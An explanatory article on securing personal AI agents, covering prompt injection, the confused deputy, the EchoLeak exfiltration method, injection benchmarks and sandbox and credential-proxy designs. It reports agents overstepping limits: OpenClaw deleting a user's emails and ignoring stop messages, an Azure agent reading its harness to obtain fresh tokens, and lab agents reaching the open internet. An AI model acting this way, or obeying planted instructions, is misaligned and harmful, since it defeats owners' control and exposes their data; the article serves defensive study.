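# Security architectures for AI agents with broad access to personal data

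## What a personal agent can reach, and how it can be turned against its owner

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person across that person's accounts, files and devices. It sorts email, keeps the calendar, fills in web forms and orders things, so it needs much of the access its owner has. Its security architecture is the set of limits engineers place on what it can read, what it can do, and how much damage follows when something goes wrong. Engineers have placed similar limits on ordinary programs for decades, but personal agents are harder to confine because a language model chooses their next action based on the text it is given, which can include text written by strangers.

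### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can open a mailbox or press a button only through the harness, the ordinary software around it that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. A tool call is a structured request by the model for the harness to do something, such as search email or send a message. In a cycle called the agent loop, the harness runs each tool call and adds the result to the text, and the model uses this longer text to produce either another tool call or a final answer.

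Suppose an owner types: "Check me in for Friday's flight and send my sister the details." A run might go like this.

1. The model emits a call to search the inbox for the airline's booking confirmation. The harness runs the search and returns the text of several emails.
2. The model picks the booking reference out of the confirmation. The airline also wants a passport number, so the model emits a call to search the owner's files, and the harness returns a passport scan.
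3. The model emits a call to the airline's check-in service with the reference, the name and the passport number. The harness submits them and returns a boarding pass.
4. The model emits a call to email the sister the flight number and times.

The model produced each step from the text so far rather than following a programmed sequence, so the same agent can handle an airline whose website its developers never saw. This also makes the agent's access hard to limit in advance, because this errand needs the inbox, the passport, the airline's service and outgoing email, and tomorrow's will need something else.

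Some tools come with the harness. Many others are connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and services. This lets an owner add, for example, a restaurant-booking service that the harness's makers never planned for. The best-known personal agents of 2026 are OpenClaw, Gemini Spark, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. OpenClaw is free software that runs on the owner's own machine and works with email, calendar, chat apps, files, the web browser and the command line. Gemini Spark works in Gmail, Docs and Slides and is gaining MCP links to services such as OpenTable and Instacart, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Muse connects to email, Instagram and Facebook, and can also connect to a car or a home, as Sheasha explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Each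 dot has its own computer and uses whichever apps the owner connects, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

Checking in for a flight is a common use of these products, and OpenClaw's home page lists it in its opening lines. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) includes a suggested prompt that tells Spark to add the details to a spreadsheet whenever a flight or hotel confirmation arrives by email. With a standing instruction like this, an incoming email starts the loop, perhaps while the owner is asleep, and anyone who knows the owner's address can send one.

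### Why the model may follow a stranger's email

An attacker has also emailed the owner this week. The email mentions the flight and asks for the owner's passport scan to be sent to an address the attacker controls. The inbox search returns this email along with the real confirmation, and the harness passes both to the model.

Both emails are untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone other than the owner could have written or altered. If the model now issues a call that sends off the passport scan, the attacker has succeeded with a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in untrusted content as if its owner had given them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces this weakness to how models receive input. The owner's request, the harness's standing instructions and the text of the emails are joined into a single sequence of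 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Models are useful because they follow instructions in that sequence, but they cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on its source.

Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection and modelled it on SQL injection, an old attack on websites. In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form, and the website passes it to the database as though its own programmers had written it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, but that fix does not work for prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral argue in *EchoLeak* (2025), a study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, that code can check structured input against a fixed format, which natural language lacks.

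A harness can wrap each email in labels that mark it as outside material. This helps, but the labels are themselves tokens, and the model usually respects them but isn't guaranteed to. Labels also don't settle which requests the agent should follow. The airline's genuine confirmation may tell the passenger to check in through a certain page and have a passport ready, and an agent that ignored this would be useless. A rule against acting on anything in an email therefore wouldn't work. The model has to work out which requests serve the owner's purpose, and an attacker can write an email that misleads it.

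The makers of these products acknowledge this risk. Sheasha, who works on Muse at Meta, writes that any such agent "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", however strong the model. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called prompt injection "still an industry-wide unsolved problem" in an announcement reproduced in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026).

### The confused deputy

If the model emits the bad call, the mail server will carry it out, because the agent has permission to send the owner's mail. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a machine. This has been known as the "confused deputy" problem since 1988, when an engineer described a case involving a compiler (a program that translates source code into something a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

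Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a compiler at Tymshare overwrote the company's billing records. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

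Every part worked as intended. Hardy blames the failure on a compiler that "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user who ran it and some from the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Later writers call this kind of permission ambient authority. A program holds it because of what the program is, and it applies to every request the program makes, whatever prompted the request.

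Hardy also considers the obvious patches, each of which has a counterpart in an agent. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers did add rules, and the condition for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Anyone who tries to list the requests that an email agent should refuse faces the same problem.

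Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user hands the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler writes through that capability, so it never has to decide whether it may write to some other file. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides with the same title as Hardy's article, gives a modern version in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file itself and passes the compiler the open file.

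An agent's mail login is a plain case of ambient authority, because one credential covers reading the airline's confirmation, writing to the sister and writing to the attacker. Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let the compiler declare whether it was using the company's authority or the user's. This more or less worked, because its programmers knew which one they meant at each point in the code. But a model under prompt injection can't make that declaration reliably. It will issue the call for the passport scan as part of the owner's errand, because the planted text has led it to do so. A person or a component other than the model therefore has to decide which authority each call gets.

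### Three conditions for data theft

Not every agent that reads a hostile email can leak a passport. Willison lists three conditions which together let an attacker steal data, and calls the combination the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- some way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

The flight errand meets all three conditions because it involves the passport scan, the inbox and outgoing email. Removing any one of these would prevent the theft, but here it would also prevent the errand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, analyses its own hostile-email example in the same way and adds that restricting an agent to fewer than three of the conditions may make it less usable.

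Owners can assemble the combination without noticing. Willison observes that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and that a single tool can provide the whole combination. His example is the official MCP connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public comments that anyone could have written, read the owner's private code, and publish proposed changes where others would see them.

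The last condition is also the easiest to underestimate, because an agent can meet it without a "send" button. Any request to an outside server is enough, including the one an app makes when it loads a picture. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used such a request. Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and the files that employee can open, and the version attacked could not send email on its own. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025, which Reddy and Gujral reconstruct. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves that email together with confidential internal material. Instructions planted in the email lead the model to put some of the confidential material into a web address within its answer. The app that displays the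 answer contacts the address automatically, which sends the material to the attacker. The employee clicks on nothing and sees, at most, what looks like a broken image.

Microsoft had put defences at each stage. A classifier (a second model trained to spot injection attempts) screened incoming text, but the wording of the email got past it. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise one way of writing a link. A browser rule restricted the sites the chat window could contact, but it permitted a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own servers.

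Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack on real victims. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used for actual data theft in a production system. That seems too strong, because the theft was a demonstration, and Willison's list of similar demonstrations against released products goes back to ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. EchoLeak differs from these in how little the victim had to do. Willison also notes that vendors usually fixed the earlier cases by closing the particular route through which the data had left, but the models still followed planted instructions.

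### Harm without an attacker

In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz gave two reasons for refusing to connect the agents Muse or dots to his email or bank. Someone could take advantage of the agents, or the agents could go beyond their owner's instructions, which can happen without a hostile email.

The best-known case involved Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose job is making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026, Yue was using OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and had told it to take no action without approval. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue switched the agent to a real inbox, it began deleting emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, as does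 OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. An industry conference speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) said it was the entire inbox, which looks like an exaggeration. A screenshot republished by Willison (2026) shows Yue repeatedly messaging the agent to stop. None of the messages worked, and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and kill its processes.

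Yue's explanation is compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval. Compaction may not be the only cause. Yue had earlier gone through OpenClaw's configuration files and tried to delete every line telling the agent to be proactive, but wrote afterwards that one might have survived.

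Either way, the rule protecting the inbox was a sentence in the model's input, and it worked only while it stayed there and the model followed it. Afterwards OpenClaw output an apology and a message that it had saved the rule to its memory as a hard rule. But the model may not follow a line in a memory file either. If the harness had refused to run any delete call until the owner approved it on a separate screen, the emails would have survived the compaction. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such controls, which sit outside the model's reasoning, mainly as a defense against attackers, and notes that they may also help prevent accidents.

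### Success rates and guarantees

Defences against all this come in two kinds, and vendors' descriptions of them are easy to confuse. Some make a bad outcome less likely. Training the model to disregard planted instructions does this, and so does a classifier like the one in Copilot. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal in a given test. Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since in web security 95% "is very much a failing grade". A little arithmetic shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

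1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, twenty emails give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success, and fifty give a 92% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. A defence that stops one email will probably stop an exact copy, so repeating the same email will work less often than the formula predicts, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than it predicts. An attacker can also send one email to each of 100,000 agents, which at the same 5% rate would succeed against about 5,000 owners.

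The other kind of defence is a guarantee, a property that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs, provided the stated assumptions are true. For the flight errand, the harness might allow outgoing email only to the sister's address listed in the owner's address book. If the model follows the planted instructions and issues a valid call to send the passport scan to the attacker, the harness will block it, however many hostile emails the attacker sends.

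Much depends on the assumptions, though, which here include that nothing the agent reads can change the address book, that the code has no bugs, and that email is the only way data can leave. The last is false, because the agent must also send a passport number to the airline through a web service, and that channel needs its own rule. In EchoLeak, two of the three defences that failed, the link filter and the browser rule, were ordinary code. The browser rule worked as Microsoft had written it, but it depended on the permitted sites not passing data on to anyone else, and one of them did.

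The Frontier Model Forum wants both strict rules and detection, because strict rules alone may limit an agent's usefulness too much and detection alone is too weak. That is reasonable, but combining them makes it more important to check which kind of protection a particular claim describes. A detector that blocks 99% of attacks does not guarantee that the agent cannot email strangers, and improving that rate would not provide the guarantee.

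Guarantees also differ in what they protect. Confidentiality means that private data reaches only the people who should have it. Integrity means that data and actions change only as the owner has authorised, so a stranger's text cannot steer them. EchoLeak breached confidentiality. The Tymshare incident leaked nothing but violated integrity. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to the integrity of information flow. The deletion of Yue's emails was also an integrity failure, though no stranger was involved.

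Willison's three conditions test only for confidentiality. An agent with no route to the outside can still delete a folder or rewrite a calendar because of instructions in an email. The flight errand is also still open to attack, even with its email rule in force. Suppose the planted email, instead of targeting the passport, falsely states that Friday's flight now departs on Saturday. The agent passes this on to the sister at her correct address, in a message containing nothing she should not see. The harness checks the recipient and lets the email through, and she arrives at the airport a day late.

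## Training the model to resist planted instructions, and measuring the result

To catch the false departure time, the agent has to notice that a stranger's email contradicts the airline's confirmation, and for now it relies on a model to do this. Developers therefore work on both the model and the text that reaches it. These defences offer no guarantee, so how far anyone can rely on them depends on how well their effectiveness has been measured.

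### Teaching the model whose instructions count

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by the channel they arrive through. The standing instructions of the developer and the harness come first, the owner's requests second, and text returned by tools last, with no authority to give orders. Developers train the model on conversations in which these conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked instruction. OpenAI researchers published this method in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". A model that has learned it should treat "send the passport scan to this address" as part of an email's content and carry on with the check-in.

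OpenAI tests the ranking against two kinds of attack (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that rank above their own. In an indirect attack, someone plants instructions in material the model receives through a tool. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters far more for a personal agent, because its user is its owner, who has little reason to attack it.

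The channel through which text reaches a model is only a rough guide to who wrote it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. It also describes one situation in which Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this situation as text that users paste in themselves. An owner who copies a hostile email into the chat and asks what it means has moved it into the owner's own channel, where ranking instructions by source gives it the owner's authority. This explains why pasted text is hard to handle, but not why Opus 5.5 handles it worse than earlier models did.

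Adversarial training uses examples of attacks to teach a model how to respond to them. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write planted instructions aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios. It then fine-tuned Gemini on these examples, which means it continued the model's training on a narrower set of data. The correct response in each example was the one that served the user's original request. Google DeepMind reports that this lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks. In one of the measurements, reported by SecurityWeek, an attack in an email scenario that kept refining its text against the target succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Adversarial training may not explain the whole drop, because the two models also differed in other ways, and 53.6% is still a high success rate. The method is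 weak against attacks unlike those in the training data.

### Marking and screening the text

Changing what the model reads takes fewer resources than training it. Besides labelling untrusted content, a harness can change how the text looks throughout so that every line shows its source, or repeat the owner's request after it. Google also inserts reminders for Gemini to keep to the user's task. These methods help the model identify where untrusted text begins and ends, but not whether it is true.

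Adding a classifier means an attack has to get past two models, and Gemini and Muse both have this kind of screening. The attacks a classifier can catch depend on where engineers put it. If it reads each incoming email in isolation, it has no information about the task the agent is doing, so it may have trouble telling the airline's request to have a passport ready from the attacker's request for a passport scan. It will also flag some harmless emails. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails and an owner receives 100 emails a day, it will raise 365 false alarms a year. If ten hostile emails arrive in the same year, almost every alarm the owner sees will be false.

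A classifier can instead examine what the agent is about to do. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to check the agent's steps and, in its tests, runs the guard just before each tool call. An email sending a passport scan to an unfamiliar address is much easier to judge than the wording of the message that prompted it. But the guard would have little basis for blocking a note telling the sister that the flight leaves on Saturday, since the recipient is right and the content is what the owner asked for. The guard is also a language model, so an attacker can try to mislead it too if its input includes the attacker's text.

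### AgentDojo

Much of the research on these defences uses AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) introduced with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates a bank, a travel booking system, the team chat service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each security test case pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. For instance, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while text planted in one of them tells the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 such combinations in the benchmark and notes that the planted text sits inside realistic content, in places where a stranger's words would naturally appear.

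When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment. For the flight errand, one check would look for a completed check-in and a message to the sister, and another would look for the passport scan in mail sent to the attacker. The checks produce two scores, utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes) and the attack success rate. Both are needed because an agent that refused every request would have a perfect security score but complete no tasks.

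AgentDojo is a limited stand-in for a real inbox. The AgentDojo paper describes the attacks and defences in the first release as relatively simple, and few of the tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, adds longer tasks and outside instructions that the agent ought to follow, such as an airline's directions for checking in. A model trained to ignore every instruction in an email could do well on AgentDojo but fail on AgentDyn. Results may also depend on where the attacker gets in. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo's four settings on two attack surfaces and found, as its title indicates, that comparisons between models on one surface did not hold on the other.

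### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Tests differ most in whether the attack is fixed or adaptive. In a fixed attack, the tester runs the same prewritten text against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes text for a particular defence and revises it after each failure. Fixed attacks take little effort to run and make it easy to compare models, but developers can train against them, so a model may score well only because it has learned that particular set of attacks.

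*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of a mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that replaces most requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the mode against prompt injection, and the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The attack contained no instruction to do anything harmful, so a classifier looking for malicious instructions would have found nothing. Rerunning the original 72 scenarios a thousand times would not have revealed the weakness, because none of them resembled Rehberger's attack.

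*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model. They covered the main approaches: changes to the prompt, extra training, and classifiers that filter text. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team also ran a competition in which over 500 people attacked the defences by hand and beat every one.

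Many of those twelve were research prototypes, and the attackers had ample computing power and many tries, so the results don't give the odds that one email will fool a commercial agent. They do show that a near-zero score against fixed attacks is almost no evidence of how a system will fare against a determined attacker. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* likewise says that weak attacks "do little to inform us" of how susceptible a system is. Google optimises its test attacks to be as strong as possible, then measures them on varied conversation histories that the attacker hasn't seen, since a real attacker wouldn't know what else was in the owner's session.

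An attacker who emails a stranger's agent can refine the attack beforehand, even if that agent gives little feedback. Anyone can install OpenClaw or subscribe to a commercial agent, practise against that copy until something works, and then send only the finished version to the stranger's inbox.

### What the newest models score

Developers now publish injection results regularly, and recent models do much better than those of a year ago. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, published by The Decoder, gives results for Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who were allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios where the agent used a web browser. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its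 own model card, so its attack success rates on those tests should be roughly no higher than Opus 5's. Cheaper models, which suit repetitive work like sorting mail, are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

The 97.13% reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. According to TechRepublic, the August figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%, so the rate fell by about a quarter if the two tests are comparable. The attacks on GPT-5.6 came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained through repeated play against defending models to find prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as also significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

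PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, provides independent evidence on Google's newest models. PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider and describes its benchmark as the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a single working attack is enough to show that Gemini 4 Carbon is not immune.

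Anthropic's 2.0% and OpenAI's 2.87% are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers up to 15 attempts, while OpenAI's rates count individual attempts. If attempts were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% would grow to about 44% over 15 tries. The tests also used different attackers, GPT-Red and Gray Swan's, and nobody knows how Opus 5 would fare against GPT-Red. A shared test would help, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved toward one with a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, run by Gray Swan staff with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

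The model may also fail more often in use than the zero failures in the browser test suggest. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an owner will meet, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass all of them about one time in twenty. They are not a random sample, because future attackers will choose their methods after seeing how the model behaves.

Attack success rates also vary a great deal with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8, which is no longer the current model, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. For a browser agent, the rate was about 31% before safeguards. The earlier Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8%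 of the time, according to VentureBeat. The coding results are therefore a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads mail and browses the web.

### A hundred attempts

An attack success rate of 1% sounds low, but if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's measurements for the late-2025 model at three attempt counts. They show how far real results can differ from the formula's predictions, which are calculated from the single-attempt rate.

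| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured figure at 100 attempts is well below the formula's result, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average chance per attempt would still be 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios instead of 63%. Any such variation lowers the measured figure, and so does resending the same email, especially when the model runs at "temperature zero", a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its output.

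An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed eventually. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure adds a tenth of a percentage point to the next attempt's chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.8%. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it, and its success rate from then on may be much higher than 1%.

Attack outcomes are also not independent across owners. Hundreds of thousands of people may run the same model in the same harness, so an email that fools one agent will probably fool many others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attack has a small chance against every agent, or that one attack in a hundred works on nearly all of them. In the second case, a single email can fool nearly every customer's agent before the developer ships a fix.

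### Whether training can finish the job

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Its post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, attributed the problem, as Willison had, to models receiving instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens. The centre called models "inherently confusable" deputies and advised designers to limit what a confused model could do. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that month about its own browser agent, comparing prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which people have never fully eliminated either.

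The National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both said that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. Opus 5's results, which came seven months later, don't overturn this view for browsers, though The Decoder's headline suggests that they may have. The view is compatible with very low rates of successful attacks, even zero on a given test, because zero across 129 scenarios doesn't show that no text will make the model misuse its authority.

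Lower success rates still prevent thefts. If attempts are independent, a 2.0% success rate over 15 attempts means about 0.13% per attempt. At that rate, one email sent to each of 100,000 agents would succeed against about 130 owners, compared with 5,000 at a rate of 5%. Attackers will also drop some targets if an email that once took an afternoon to write now takes weeks. Google makes the same argument for its own layers of defence, and adds that attackers may be pushed towards methods that are easier to spot.

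A resistant model also makes the rest of the architecture work better. Rules enforced by the harness will block fewer runs partway through, so fewer of the owner's errands will go unfinished because of an attack that failed. If the agent asks for approval, fewer of the requests will come from an attacker, and the owner will be less likely to approve one by mistake. The false departure time breaks no rule about recipients, so much depends on whether the model checks the stranger's claim against the airline's confirmation before writing to the sister.

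Giving an agent more access can offset the gains from training it to resist attacks. If designers halve the attack success rate but connect the agent to a bank account as well as an inbox, the owner may be worse off, because the expected loss depends on both how often attacks succeed and what a successful attack can reach.

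## Isolating the agent and hiding its credentials

Designers may not be able to stop every hostile email from fooling the model, but they can use ordinary engineering to limit what a fooled model can reach. Sheasha explains that Meta designed Muse, which it launched in September 2026, on the assumption that the agent may be under attack at any time. Meta had reason to assume this, since its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, written when the model behind Muse went into the Meta AI assistant, describes the model as susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent, like many of its rivals. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that some injections got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch.

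Microsoft came to the same view after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. Its job differs from a personal agent's, but it also reads text that strangers can write and holds powerful credentials. In an early test, its GitHub access token expired. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent read the source code of its own harness, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens to disk. The harness was supposed to control the agent's access, but it sat on a file system that the agent could read.

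The same weakness could undermine a rule that lets the flight assistant email only people in the owner's address book. If the model can run commands on the computer that stores the rule, a planted instruction may lead it to change the rule before sending an email. This is a practical concern for Muse, which writes its own tools and can edit itself. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that a harness designed to be modified cannot reliably enforce limits on how it is modified. In NVIDIA's scheme, the model and the harness only propose actions, and a layer beneath them that the agent cannot alter or skip decides whether to allow them.

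### A sandbox around the agent and its tools

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, network connections and system functions a program can use. Agents mostly run in one of two kinds of sandbox, containers or virtual machines (VMs). A container is a group of programs that the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps apart from everything else on the machine. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug can let a program escape. A VM is a simulated computer with its own kernel. To escape, a program inside it has to exploit a flaw in the simulation, which is usually harder.

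Muse puts a container inside a VM. Each owner gets a separate VM in Meta's cloud, with a web browser and with storage for the data and credentials of every service the owner connects. The harness, the owner's working files and the agent's tools all run in a container within that VM. Sheasha lists several restrictions on the container:

- It has its own file system, apart from the one that holds the owner's more sensitive data.
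- A program that becomes root, the all-powerful administrator of a Linux system, has that power only inside the container. The rest of the VM treats it as an ordinary user.
- Programs in the container cannot use some kernel functions at all, and they lack the privileges needed to tamper with other running programs or reconfigure the network.

The services that protect the owner run in the same VM but outside the container. Some store credentials and supervise outgoing traffic. Another runs separate models and classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model.

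An attacker who broke out of the container would therefore reach one owner's credentials and the software that supervises that owner's agent. Breaking out of the VM could be much worse. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports a flaw of this kind that could have let a Muse user into sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta itself could also technically look inside the VM, though it plans a Confidential VM that only the owner can unlock.

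Microsoft isolates its agent more strongly than Meta does. The agent's tools and the code its model writes run in a microVM, a small VM that starts quickly and has its own kernel. Microsoft chose this over a container because containers share a kernel. Its *Security overview* lists the credential manager and the network proxy as separate services outside the microVM. In Meta's Muse, the container shares a kernel with the services that protect it, so one serious kernel bug might expose them all, though Meta's restrictions on kernel functions make such a bug harder to reach.

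Designers also disagree about where the harness belongs. Microsoft moved it out of the sandbox after the GitHub incident, so that the agent could no longer read or change it. Muse keeps it inside, as does OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents securely. OpenShell starts the harness, its plugins and its MCP connections within one boundary, and gives any subagent a sandbox with limits the subagent cannot exceed. Keeping the harness inside is safe only if no protection depends on the harness.

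The boundary may have to hold even when there is no attacker. NVIDIA notes that within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents exceeding their intended limits, including one case where agents found an unexpected route from a lab environment to the open internet. Those agents ran with reduced safeguards, so the reports are weak evidence of how often a consumer product would do this.

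If an email in the flight errand tells the model to search the computer for saved passwords or to install a program, the sandbox confines both the search and the program to the container. But the errand needs the inbox and the passport scan, so the agent must be able to reach both from inside the sandbox.

A large amount of data can leave a sandbox through a connection its designers allow. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026), a software developer, describes asking Muse to archive every file it could reach and send the archive to a connected Google Drive account. Muse sent 6.8 GB of files, including Meta's internal documentation, memory files, agent logs and SSH keys, which let one computer log in to another. Scripts in the archive confirm that Muse runs in the kind of container Sheasha describes. James did not escape the container or establish whether the keys worked.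 The owner requested this transfer, but a planted instruction would use the same connection.

### Credentials the agent can use but never see

An agent needs a credential to read mail, usually a token that the mail provider issues when the owner connects the account. If the token is in the agent's files or the model's input, a planted instruction can lead the model to send it to an attacker. While the token is valid, the attacker could then read the mailbox from another computer without going through the agent or anything that supervises it.

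Designers prevent this by giving the agent a substitute. For the inbox search in the flight errand, it works like this:

1. A credential service outside the sandbox stores the real token and gives the agent a meaningless string in its place.
2. The model emits a call to search the inbox, and the mail tool builds a request containing the substitute.
3. The request reaches a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks where the request is going, then replaces the substitute with the real token.
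4. The mail provider accepts the request and returns the emails. The token never enters the sandbox.

If the model follows an instruction to send the attacker its email credentials, it can send only the substitute, which the mail provider will reject. This protection is guaranteed as long as the proxy works correctly and the real token has not leaked into the sandbox by another route. Anthropic uses the same reasoning in a description of its own sandboxes, quoted in *How we contain Claude across products* (Willison, 2026). A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be leaked from it by an attacker, the user or the model itself.

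According to Mathrubhumi, Muse uses surrogate tokens of this kind. Meta says that passwords the owner types into Muse's browser go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. For purchases, the payment service Link generates a card number that works only once, so someone who stole it after the purchase could not use it.

A substitute can still do harm inside the sandbox, because the proxy accepts it there. Microsoft therefore limits each one to a single tool call, destination, operation and use. A substitute for uploading code to one GitHub project will not work for another project, for administering the first one, or for a second upload. OpenShell also guards against credentials that arrive from outside. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) explains that when an agent calls a model through OpenShell's router, the router removes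 any key the agent supplied and inserts the real one. This should stop an attack in which a planted email gives the agent the attacker's own key, so that the owner's data goes to the attacker's account at a service the agent may contact.

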